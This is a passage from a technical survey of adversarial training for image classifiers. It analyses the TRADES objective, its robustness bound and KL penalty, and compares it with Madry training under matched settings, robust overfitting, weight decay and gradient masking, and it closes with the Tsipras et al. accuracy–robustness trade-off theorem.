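3. The boundary error counts images that are close to the boundary and correctly classified. Dropping the condition "correctly classified" can only raise the count, so the boundary error is at most the share of all images within ε of the boundary.
4. An image is within ε of the boundary exactly when some *x*′ within the budget gives *f*(*x*′)*f*(*x*) ≤ 0. Dividing this product by a positive λ leaves its sign alone.
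5. Each loss in the paper equals 1 at zero and never increases as its argument rises, so φ is at least 1 whenever the product is negative or zero. It is never below 0 otherwise. The average of φ at the worst *x*′ is therefore at least the share of images close to the boundary.

Step 3 removes the label from the penalty. A misclassified image close to the boundary counts once in the robust error but twice in the bound, once in each term. The penalty therefore also discourages changes to wrong predictions, including changes that would correct them. But Zhang and colleagues note that, without the label, the penalty can also use unlabelled images.

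The theorem motivates minimising the surrogate loss and the penalty together. Zhang and colleagues report that, on the striped data, the resulting classifier tends to the Bayes classifier when λ is very large and to the constant classifier when λ is very small. Varying λ between these extremes adjusts the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in TRADES.

### What "tight" means

Zhang and colleagues describe the bound as tight because of their Theorem 3.2. Under this theorem, for a loss that tends to zero for large arguments and any θ between 0 and 1, there is a data distribution, a classifier and a λ for which *R*_rob(*f*) − *R*\*_nat equals θ and the two sides of the bound are almost equal. No smaller formula built from the same two quantities could therefore hold for every distribution and classifier, although the bound may still be far too high on any particular dataset.

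The proof also uses a special case, in which the classifier's score is negative everywhere but the positive label is more likely. For example, let the label be positive 80% of the time at every input, let the score be −0.001 everywhere, and use the hinge loss. The robust error is 0.8 and the Bayes classifier's error is 0.2, a difference of 0.6. The average hinge loss is 1.0006 and the lowest possible is 0.4, so the first term of the bound is 0.6006. If λ is one millionth, the product of the two scores divided by λ is 1, so the penalty is zero and the two sides of the inequality differ by only 0.0006.

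This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero. The example shows that the bound on natural error can be exact, but not how closely the penalty follows the boundary error, which is the part of the bound that TRADES introduced.

### A test on two digits

Zhang and colleagues also tested the bound numerically. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 on MNIST, using the hinge loss and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and estimated both sides of the inequality on test images with a 20-step PGD attack. The two sides differed by between 0.0059 and 0.0068 for four values of λ, which they took as confirmation that the bound is tight.

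These differences are small only because the errors are small. At λ = 3 the network's robust accuracy was 99.41%, so the left side was 0.0059, and the right side was twice as large, at 0.0118. For the other values of λ, the ratio was between 1.9 and 2.2. If the same ratio held for the Madry network on CIFAR-10, which has a robust error of 54%, the bound would exceed 100%.

The task also avoids two possible sources of looseness in the bound. A normally trained network made no test errors on the two digits, so the bound double-counts hardly any misclassified images. For the hinge loss, ψ⁻¹ is the identity. The factor of two therefore comes almost entirely from replacing the count of images near the boundary with the penalty. On data with more errors, step 3 would widen the gap.

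### From the theorem to the algorithm

The objective used for neural networks differs from the theorem in four respects. First, it omits ψ⁻¹. Zhang and colleagues did this for simplicity and relied on λ to compensate roughly. The omission makes no difference for the hinge loss, but for the logistic loss ψ⁻¹ is very steep near zero. Halving the excess loss from 0.02 to 0.01 therefore lowers the bound on excess error only from 17 percentage points to 12.

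The position of λ also changes. The theorem divides the product of the two scores by λ inside φ, while the algorithm multiplies the whole penalty by 1/λ. For example, with the hinge loss, a score product of 1 and λ = 2, the theorem's penalty is 0.5 and the algorithm's is zero. The theorem holds for every positive λ, but when 1/λ multiplies the whole penalty, the argument of step 5 needs 1/λ to be at least 1, because a smaller multiplier could reduce the penalty for a changed prediction to below 1.

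The theorem covers only two classes, so it does not apply directly to CIFAR-10, which has ten. Zhang and colleagues extended the objective by replacing φ with a loss that is calibrated for many classes, meaning that minimising the loss also minimises the error. They call this extension a heuristic and prove no bound for it.

The TRADES paper writes the penalty as a cross-entropy between the outputs at *x* and *x*′, but implementations use KL divergence. *SORA* (2026) gives the usual recipe for CIFAR-10, with KL in both the attack and the penalty, ten PGD steps and β = 6. This recipe puts the output for the unchanged image first in the KL divergence. The order matters because KL is not symmetric. For example, KL from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) is 0.226, while KL in the opposite direction is 0.311.

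Cross-entropy between two outputs equals their KL divergence plus the entropy of the output at *x*, a measure of how undecided that output is. The attack leaves the output at *x* alone, so both versions lead it to the same *x*′. They differ in the bound. With two classes, the cross-entropy is at least 0.69 whenever the predicted class changes, so a suitable multiple of it still bounds the share of changed predictions. KL does not have this property:

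| Probability of the first class at *x* and *x*′ | Does the prediction change? | KL | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | Yes | 0.0008 | 0.694 |
| 0.99 and 0.60 | No | 0.459 | 0.515 |

In the notes to their code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues stress that the loss in the penalty should be classification-calibrated. They contrast this with adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that penalised the ℓ2 distance between the two sets of scores. But the KL version of TRADES lacks the property that step 5 relies on. The theorem motivates splitting the objective into two terms, but experiments have to justify the choice of the KL penalty.

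### Why the search needs a random start

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 and trained in batches of 128 images with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

1. The program copies each image and adds a small random number to every pixel value of the copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001.
2. It takes ten PGD steps of size 0.007 that increase the difference between the network's outputs for the original and the copy, and clips the copy to the budget after each step.
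3. It computes the ordinary loss on the original and adds β times the difference between the two outputs.
4. It moves the weights against the gradient of this sum.

Madry training updates the weights using only the attacked image, while TRADES uses both the original image and the attacked one, as *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) points out.

Without the random numbers in step 1, the attack would never begin. At *x*′ = *x* the two outputs are identical, so their difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. With two classes, this is easy to see from the formula. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of the correct class at *x* and *x*′, and let *z*′ be the log-odds at *x*′, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). Then

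$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL} = (q - p)\,\nabla_{x'} z'$$

When *q* = *p*, this gradient is zero in every pixel. If PGD started at the original image, it would stay there, the penalty would be zero for every image, and TRADES would reduce to normal training. Starting at a tiny offset from the image is enough to prevent this, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient. However small the gradient is, the next step has the full size of 0.007, and five steps can reach the edge of the budget.

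The attack in Madry training can start from the unchanged image because the cross-entropy with the correct label generally has a nonzero gradient there. Its random start only varies the perturbations.

The formula also shows that, because the attack doesn't use the label, it can start by making the network more confident in the right answer. This happens when the random offset raises the probability of the correct class, which makes *q* − *p* positive, so the next step raises that probability further. The change is harmless, but it still increases the KL divergence. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 gives a KL of 0.144, while moving from 0.9 down to 0.6 gives 0.226. An attack on the cross-entropy with the correct label always starts by lowering the probability of the correct class. Zhang and colleagues expected a more thorough search to improve the defence.

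The same procedure can also be used to attack trained models. The attack library torchattacks includes a version with the 0.001 offset and ten steps of 2/255.

### The two losses on two images

Two examples show how the objectives weigh different mistakes. Both have two classes, and the attack has already found *x*′. On the first image, the attack lowers the network's probability for the correct class from 0.9 to 0.6. On the second, the attack lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2.

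| Probability of the correct class at *x* and *x*′ | Madry loss | TRADES loss, β = 1 | TRADES loss, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.332 | 1.463 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 1.609 | 1.232 | 1.373 |

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at *x* and 0.6 at *x*′ for one image, and 0.3 and 0.2 for another. The Madry loss depends only on the probability at *x*′, so it is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 for the first image and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 for the second. The TRADES loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 plus β times a KL divergence of 0.226 for the first image, and −ln 0.3 = 1.204 plus β times a KL divergence of 0.028 for the second.

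In both examples, the attack reduces the probability of the correct class by a third, which raises the cross-entropy by 0.405. The KL penalty is eight times larger for the image that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack than for the image that it misclassifies both times. The Madry loss is three times as high for the misclassified image, but at β = 6 the larger KL penalty makes the TRADES loss higher for the correctly classified one.

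At β = 1 the TRADES loss is lower than the Madry loss for both images. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* that this is always true with two classes if the attack lowers the probability of the correct class. The Madry loss exceeds the ordinary loss by ln(*p*/*q*), and the TRADES loss exceeds it by the KL penalty. This penalty is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) plus a term for the wrong class that is negative when *q* is less than *p*. Because *p* is at most 1, the penalty is never larger than ln(*p*/*q*).

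Wu and colleagues conclude that splitting the loss makes TRADES easier to optimise than the Madry objective, and that this is why it tolerates values of β well above 1. The inequality alone can't establish this, because dividing any loss by ten makes it smaller without making the network easier to train. At β = 6, the TRADES loss can also be larger than the Madry loss, as it is for the image with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6.

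### How the KL penalty moves the weights

The gradients show more directly how each loss changes the network. The KL penalty depends on the weights through the outputs at both *x* and *x*′, so *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) splits the penalty's gradient into two parts. One treats the output at *x* as fixed, and the other treats the output at *x*′ as fixed.

For two classes, let *z* and *z*′ be the log-odds of the correct class at *x* and *x*′. If gradient descent could move the two outputs independently, it would change their log-odds by the following amounts per unit of step size:

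$$\text{at } x:\;\; (1-p) - \beta\,p(1-p)(z - z') \qquad\qquad \text{at } x':\;\; \beta\,(p - q)$$

The term 1 − *p* comes from the ordinary loss, and everything with β comes from the penalty. The Madry loss pushes only the output at *x*′, by 1 − *q*. The table gives the values for the two images, with positive numbers meaning a push towards the correct class.

| Probabilities | Loss | Push at *x* | Push at *x*′ |
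|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | Madry | 0 | +0.40 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | TRADES, β = 1 | −0.06 | +0.30 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | TRADES, β = 6 | −0.87 | +1.80 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | Madry | 0 | +0.80 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | TRADES, β = 1 | +0.59 | +0.10 |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | TRADES, β = 6 | +0.02 | +0.60 |

For the correctly classified image, TRADES at β = 6 strongly pushes the probability of the correct class up at *x*′, but it also pushes that probability down at *x*. This happens because the penalty shrinks as the two outputs get closer, and lowering confidence on the unchanged image is one way to bring them closer. Madry training never directly pushes the network to lower the probability of the correct class.

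For the misclassified image, normal training would push the output at *x* towards the correct class by 0.70. At β = 6, the penalty cancels all but 0.02 of this. TRADES still pushes the output at *x*′ upwards, but only to match the wrong prediction at *x*. Once both probabilities are 0.3, the penalty is zero and only the ordinary loss pushes towards the correct class. This is the practical effect of dropping "correctly classified" in step 3. Several later methods change how TRADES treats misclassified images.

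In a real network, the same weights produce both outputs, and *x* and *x*′ are nearly the same image, so an update that raises one probability will often raise the other too. The numbers describe how the loss pushes each output, not the final result.

Low confidence can also reduce the TRADES loss without making the network more robust. Suppose the network halves all its scores. On the correctly classified image, the probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.75 and 0.55. No prediction changes, so natural and robust accuracy stay the same. The Madry loss on this image rises from 0.511 to 0.597, and the TRADES loss at β = 1 rises from 0.332 to 0.373. But at β = 6 the TRADES loss falls from 1.463 to 0.799. Wu and colleagues prove a more general result for two classes. If two networks make the same predictions throughout the budget and one always has higher entropy, that network's penalty is no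 larger on images whose prediction the attack changes. On other images they need the extra assumption that the attack shifts the probabilities by the same amount in both networks. They see high entropy as an aid to learning robustness, but the halved scores show that lower confidence alone can account for part of the reduction in the penalty.

The balance between the two terms also changes during training. A network with random weights gives nearly the same output for every image, so the penalty starts close to zero, while the ordinary loss on ten classes starts near 2.3. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) measured the gradients and found that the ordinary loss dominates TRADES in the first epochs, which keeps the early updates relatively stable. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) tracks the gradients of the two terms separately to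 study instability that sometimes appears during training.

With more than two classes, the gradient at *x* has a more complicated structure. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, derived it for any number of classes:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j} = q_j - p_j \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j\,p_k\,\big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]$$

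Here *z*_*j* and *z*′_*j* are the raw scores of class *j* at *x* and *x*′. The gradient at *x*′ is that of ordinary cross-entropy training, with the network's output at *x* in place of the correct label. For each pair of classes, the gradient at *x* compares the gap between their scores before and after the attack, as a squared-error loss would, and weights the difference by *p*_*j* *p*_*k*.

Cui and colleagues checked this by training a network with the two parts of the KL penalty written as separate losses. On CIFAR-100, the network reached 62.54% natural accuracy and 30.20% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 62.87% and 30.29% for the usual KL penalty.

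Suppose the network mistakes a deer for a dog, giving the image probabilities of 0.2 for deer, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for cat. The weights are then 0.14 for deer and dog, 0.07 for dog and cat, and 0.02 for deer and cat. Both of the larger weights involve dog, so the penalty mainly preserves the gaps between the wrong answer and the other classes. Cui and colleagues argue that such images misdirect training and make it unstable. They replaced each image's own probabilities in the weights with the average for its true class, and also let the squared-error part act on the output at *x*′. With both changes, natural and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose.

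## Which of the two objectives does better when tested alike?

Zhang and colleagues presented TRADES as a large improvement on Madry training. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 20 PGD steps and a maximum perturbation of 0.031. They say the networks all had the same architecture, a residual network 34 layers deep and ten times the standard width.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
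|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At β = 6, the TRADES network's robust accuracy was 9.6 points higher than the Madry network's, and its accuracy on unchanged images was 2.4 points lower. At β = 1, TRADES did better on both measures. A normally trained network of the same design reached 95.29% accuracy on unchanged images, which is 8.0 points higher than the Madry network, 6.7 higher than TRADES at β = 1 and 10.4 higher than TRADES at β = 6. On MNIST the two methods nearly tied, with robust accuracy of 96.01% for Madry and 96.07% for TRADES.

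TRADES's lead on CIFAR-10 has held up under stronger attacks. With 1,000 PGD steps instead of 20, the accuracy of the TRADES network trained at β = 6 fell only to 56.43%. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives AutoAttack leaderboard scores of 53.08% for the same network and 44.04% for the original Madry network. The TRADES network is therefore more robust, but the objective may not be the reason, because the two networks also differed in how long they trained and in other settings unrelated to either objective.

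### Reading the β curve

Zhang and colleagues also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β. The last column below shows how many points of natural accuracy were lost for each point of robust accuracy gained over the row above.

| β | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Price of one robust point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 0.16 |
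| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 0.51 |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 1.59 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 3.03 |

Each row is one point on a curve, with natural accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other. The first gains in robust accuracy come with a small loss of natural accuracy, and the loss per point gained grows steadily as β increases. Going from β = 4 to β = 5 lowers natural accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4 points, and the reported spread at β = 5 is ±0.33, so even that gain is uncertain. On MNIST, the same sweep raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered natural accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

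Comparing one point from each method's trade-off curve doesn't show which method is better. TRADES reaches 87.01% natural and 44.68% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. If two papers reported these results as separate methods, the second would look six points more robust, even though both are TRADES. To show that one method is better, an experiment has to compare robust accuracy at equal natural accuracy or find a setting where one method is higher on both. Madry training also has a curve, which can be traced by changing the ε used in training. If the two curves cross, the better method depends on how much natural accuracy the user wants to keep.

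By this standard, the original result favored TRADES, because the β = 1 network beat the Madry network on both natural and robust accuracy. It remained unclear whether a Madry network trained with the TRADES network's recipe would have done as badly.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the Madry experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy throughout training. Training programs usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten at fixed points. Robust accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut at epoch 100. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept decreasing, a pattern Rice and colleagues called robust overfitting.

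Robust accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued on every dataset tested. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it fell by 6.6 points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet. Under an ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10, it fell by only 2.7 points. Such drops are rare in ordinary training, where practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

TRADES overfits too. Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code with the longer Madry schedule and got nearly the same pattern:

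| Training | Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Madry | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.9% | 49.4% |

Within each column, the two objectives differ by less than a percentage point. The original comparison was in effect between the best TRADES checkpoint and the final Madry checkpoint, because the released TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, while the Madry recipe runs for 200 epochs.

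With the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, the best Madry checkpoint reached 57.7%, against the 56.6% published for TRADES. With Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger PGD the figures were 56.8% and 55.0%. Early stopping therefore removed the whole lead and left Madry training one to two points ahead. (Rice and colleagues give the depth of the network as 28 layers and Zhang and colleagues as 34. A shallower network would, if anything, have handicapped Madry training.)

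Picking the checkpoint with the best test accuracy overstates how well a model does, because the test images influence the choice. The effect is small here. When Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images instead, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% at its best checkpoint.

Other remedies for overfitting worked less well than stopping training early. Rice and colleagues trained the same network to the end with penalties on large weights, with cutout (which masks a patch of each image) and with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). Final robust accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 51.2%. Smoother learning-rate schedules made robust accuracy change more smoothly during training but lowered its peak. Wider networks were more robust at every stage, but long training reduced their robustness just as clearly.

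Overfitting also partly explains why the original wide Madry network did much worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images. It can't explain the whole gap, because Rice and colleagues' network still failed on 43% of attacked test images at its best checkpoint.

### Weight decay

Rice and colleagues' comparison was also flawed, because they trained their Madry networks with a weight decay of 0.0005, while the TRADES code used 0.0002. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. Pang and colleagues noticed the mismatch when they reviewed the settings of 21 published methods, which used three different weight decay values, 30 to 300 training epochs, and batch sizes from 32 to 256.

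They then trained the 34-layer wide network with each objective in the same code base, using a budget of 8/255, and kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD. When generating attack images, they tried batch normalisation both with statistics from the current batch, as Mądry and colleagues did, and with running averages, as Zhang and colleagues did.

| Objective | Weight decay | Statistics | Natural accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
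|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 0.0002 | Batch | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| Madry | 0.0005 | Batch | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Madry | 0.0005 | Running | 87.38% | 56.04% | 51.93% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | Batch | 84.50% | 54.60% | 50.94% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | Running | 85.17% | 54.58% | 51.54% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | Batch | 84.04% | 57.41% | 53.83% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | Running | 85.48% | 57.45% | 53.80% |

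For Madry training, the higher weight decay raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.5 points and leaves natural accuracy almost unchanged.

The disagreement also appears in the table. Madry training with Rice and colleagues' settings (second row) beats TRADES with its original settings (fifth row) by 2.0 points under PGD, close to the lead Rice and colleagues reported. In the three pairs with matched settings, TRADES is instead more robust, by 1.6 to 2.2 points under AutoAttack, but 1.6 to 2.0 points less accurate on unchanged images.

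Network size affects this trade-off. At the higher weight decay, Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 gained only 0.3 to 0.5 points of robust accuracy from TRADES and lost 2.0 to 2.3 points of natural accuracy. A network twice as wide as the one in the table gained 1.0 to 1.3 points and lost 1.1 to 1.2.

### Moving the Madry curve

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) ran a similar comparison with a 28-layer wide network. They used a weight decay of 0.0005 throughout, chose checkpoints using held-out images, and tested with parts of AutoAttack plus MultiTargeted, an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. They also trained Madry networks with a larger ε than the test ε, which was 8/255 for every row below.

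| Training | ε in training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| Madry | 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% |
| Madry | 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% |

When both are trained with the same ε, TRADES has 1.1 points higher robust accuracy and 2.1 points lower natural accuracy than the Madry objective. The lead in robust accuracy is probably real, because the Madry baseline is an average over ten runs with a spread of only ±0.23 points. However, Gowal and colleagues kept the better of two runs for TRADES, which may account for a tenth of a point of the lead. They concluded that TRADES is the stronger method and that Rice and colleagues were wrong to call the two equal.

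Their own experiment with ε weakens that conclusion. When trained at ε = 9.6/255, the Madry network comes within 0.1 points of TRADES in robust accuracy and is 0.9 points ahead in natural accuracy. Most of the TRADES lead in the matched comparison therefore looks like a different point on much the same trade-off curve between natural and robust accuracy. The evidence for this is thin. Natural accuracy for the Madry baseline varied by ±1.20 between runs, which probably explains why it was higher at 9.6/255 than at 8.8/255. With extra unlabelled training images, the larger ε closed only about a third of the gap in robust accuracy between Madry and TRADES. Gowal and colleagues add that TRADES didn't benefit from a larger ε in the same way, but they give no figures.

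They also swapped the attacks used inside the two objectives. Madry training with the KL attack from TRADES reached 88.21% natural and 48.53% robust accuracy, a gain of 3.4 points in natural accuracy and a loss of 2.3 in robust accuracy from changing the attack alone. TRADES with the cross-entropy attack from Madry training reached 83.01% and 52.76%, better than ordinary TRADES on both measures. Some of the difference between the methods therefore comes from how they search for perturbations, not from what they penalise.

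Whether TRADES appears to lead can depend on the attack. Under a 40-step PGD attack, Gowal and colleagues' Madry network scored 53.87% and their TRADES network 53.85%, and only stronger attacks showed a clear difference. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 results are similar, with a difference of 0.02 points under PGD and 0.45 under AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues tested with PGD, so they may have found a tie partly because their attack was too weak to reveal a one-point lead.

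Other changes to training can also easily produce a difference this small. Gowal and colleagues kept a running average of the weights during Madry training and tested the averaged network. This added 1.4 points of robust accuracy, slightly more than switching to TRADES did.

### When TRADES overstates robustness

TRADES sometimes produces a network that only seems robust. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the same settings (β = 3, batch size 256, constant learning rate 0.1) but different random seeds. One network scored 24.4% under 10-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, an ordinary difference. Another scored higher under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2% on its own, a sign of gradient masking.

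Li, Liang and their co-authors counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. On CIFAR-100, with a learning rate of 0.1, they found these numbers of unstable runs out of ten:

| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate helps at β = 3. With batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05, but none were at 0.01. At β = 1, all ten runs were unstable even at 0.01. Cutting the learning rate during training, as most recipes do, did not help at β = 1 either, and all three runs were unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. The three runs at β = 3 with this schedule were all stable.

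The problem is rarer on CIFAR-10. With batches of 256, one run in six was unstable at β = 1, and none in six at either β = 3 or β = 6. Six stable runs are weak evidence, because a method that failed a quarter of the time would still produce six in a row about 18% of the time. But AutoAttack scores also support the original TRADES network at β = 6 and the retrained ones. The findings cast more doubt on results on datasets with many classes and on the low-β end of any curve measured with PGD alone. Masking becomes more common as β falls, so it can inflate that end of the curve and change its shape.

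Unstable runs leave traces during training. One is a rise in a quantity called FOSC (first-order stationary condition), which measures how far an attack was from finished when it stopped. For an ℓ∞ budget it equals

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \delta \cdot g$$

where δ is the change that the attack found and *g* is the gradient of the loss at the attacked image. Take a single pixel with ε = 8 and a gradient of 0.5. If the attack ended at δ = +8, FOSC is 4 − 4 = 0, because no allowed move would raise the loss further. If it ended at δ = −8, FOSC is 4 + 4 = 8, because the gradient points back across the whole allowed range. In an unstable network the loss surface is so jagged that the gradient changes direction from step to step, and PGD often stops in places like this.

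Accuracy on attacked training images can even rise above accuracy on unchanged ones, which means the perturbations have begun to help the network. In one unstable run, the gradient of the KL penalty spiked in the epoch when the instability began, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed steady. Li, Liang and their co-authors infer that the network had overfitted to the KL attack, so that the attack no longer changed its output much. This can happen because the loss surface has become rougher, as well as because the network has become robust. The evidence is suggestive, but the detailed analysis covers only a few runs.

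Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large update, so the remedy is to provoke one with random noise. The training program computes FOSC on validation images after each epoch. If the value exceeds a threshold, the program adds noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It never saves a checkpoint with a high FOSC. With the same seeds that had produced unstable networks, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, close to the 20.1% of ordinary runs, while natural accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.9%.

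Gradient masking can also make TRADES look worse than it is. Masking inflates PGD accuracy, so a researcher who uses that accuracy to select a checkpoint from an unstable run will tend to pick a masked one. Its measured accuracy then drops under AutoAttack, which makes it an easy baseline for new methods to beat.

### What a fair comparison has to control

Recent papers use more uniform training recipes but still tend to compare methods at a single point on the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses the same optimiser, weight decay and budget for all methods, with the TRADES weight β fixed at 6, and *SORA* also uses β = 6 in all its experiments. A new method with higher natural accuracy and slightly lower robustness than TRADES at β = 6 may be no better than TRADES at β = 4.

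A fair comparison needs the same perturbation budget, even to the third significant figure. Zhang and colleagues used 0.031, slightly less than 8/255, and Pang and colleagues trained and tested TRADES at both. Over five runs, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255, a difference as large as some improvements that papers report.

PGD accuracy is not enough to compare the objectives either, because it can understate a loss of robustness. Pang and colleagues tried a variant of Madry training that stops the attack early on training images. It raised natural accuracy from 86.07% to 88.81% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points under 10-step PGD, but by 2.4 points under AutoAttack.

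The two methods must be compared using the same architecture, training data and training settings. In Pang and colleagues' wide network, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 with the learning rate held at 0.1 lowered PGD accuracy from 56.60% to 50.17%, a much larger effect than the choice of objective had. Checkpoints should be chosen by the same rule for both methods, using held-out images, and for TRADES the rule should include a check for gradient masking.

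Comparing the two objectives requires training networks at several values of β for TRADES and of the training ε for Madry, then plotting natural against robust accuracy as a curve for each objective. The same table of results should include a normally trained network of the same architecture, a baseline that Bunzel notes is missing from RobustBench.

Finally, one run per setting is too few to compare the objectives on both robust and natural accuracy. In Gowal and colleagues' ten baseline runs, robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points and natural accuracy by ±1.20. A one-point difference between single runs is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference in robust accuracy, but weak evidence of one in natural accuracy.

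## Does a classifier that is both accurate and robust exist?

Networks trained with either objective fall well short of the 95% natural and 95% robust accuracy that the definitions allow. If some classifier reaches both on real images, the shortfall comes from how people build and train networks. If none does, part of the shortfall comes from the data, and no objective can remove that part. The striped example showed that data can make a shortfall unavoidable, but it required an attacker strong enough to change the true label.

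### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which a tiny budget is enough. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has *d* + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

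The last *d* features are independent and normally distributed, with a small mean η*y* and standard deviation 1. If *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one of these features matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06*y* from every weak feature. This moves the mean of the features' average from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so the average now has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same budget can't flip the sign of the first feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has natural and robust accuracy both equal to *p*.

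The linear example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones worked in a similar way, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, however complex. If natural accuracy is at least 1 − δ, *p* is at least 1/2 and ε is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof uses the fact that the shift gives the weak features exactly the distribution they normally have for the opposite label. The first feature and the weak features can indicate the same label or different labels. Let *a* be the probability that the classifier predicts the other label when they agree, and *b* the probability that it predicts the first feature's label when they disagree, each averaged over the two labels.

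1. On unchanged inputs, the weak features indicate the true label. The first feature agrees with them with probability *p*, and the classifier then errs with probability *a*. Otherwise they conflict, and it errs with probability *b*. The natural error is therefore *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is at most δ.
2. Under attack, the weak features indicate the wrong label. With probability *p* the first feature is right, and the classifier is right only if it sides with that feature. With probability 1 − *p* the first feature is wrong too, and the classifier is right only if it goes against both. Its accuracy is therefore *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*.
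3. Multiplying the inequality from step 1 by *p*/(1 − *p*) gives *p*²*a*/(1 − *p*) + *pb* ≤ *p*δ/(1 − *p*). Since *p* is at least 1/2, *p*²/(1 − *p*) is at least 1 − *p*, so the left side is at least the accuracy in step 2. Robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under this one attack, which completes the proof.

For *p* = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19 × 0.01, or 19%. Conflicts where the first feature is wrong make up 5% of unchanged inputs, so a classifier with 1% natural error can follow that feature in at most a fifth of them. The attack turns 95% of inputs into conflicts where the first feature is right, and the classifier can classify at most a fifth of these correctly, or 19% of all inputs. With 4% natural error the limit rises to 76%, and with 5% it reaches 95%, which the classifier that uses only the first feature attains.

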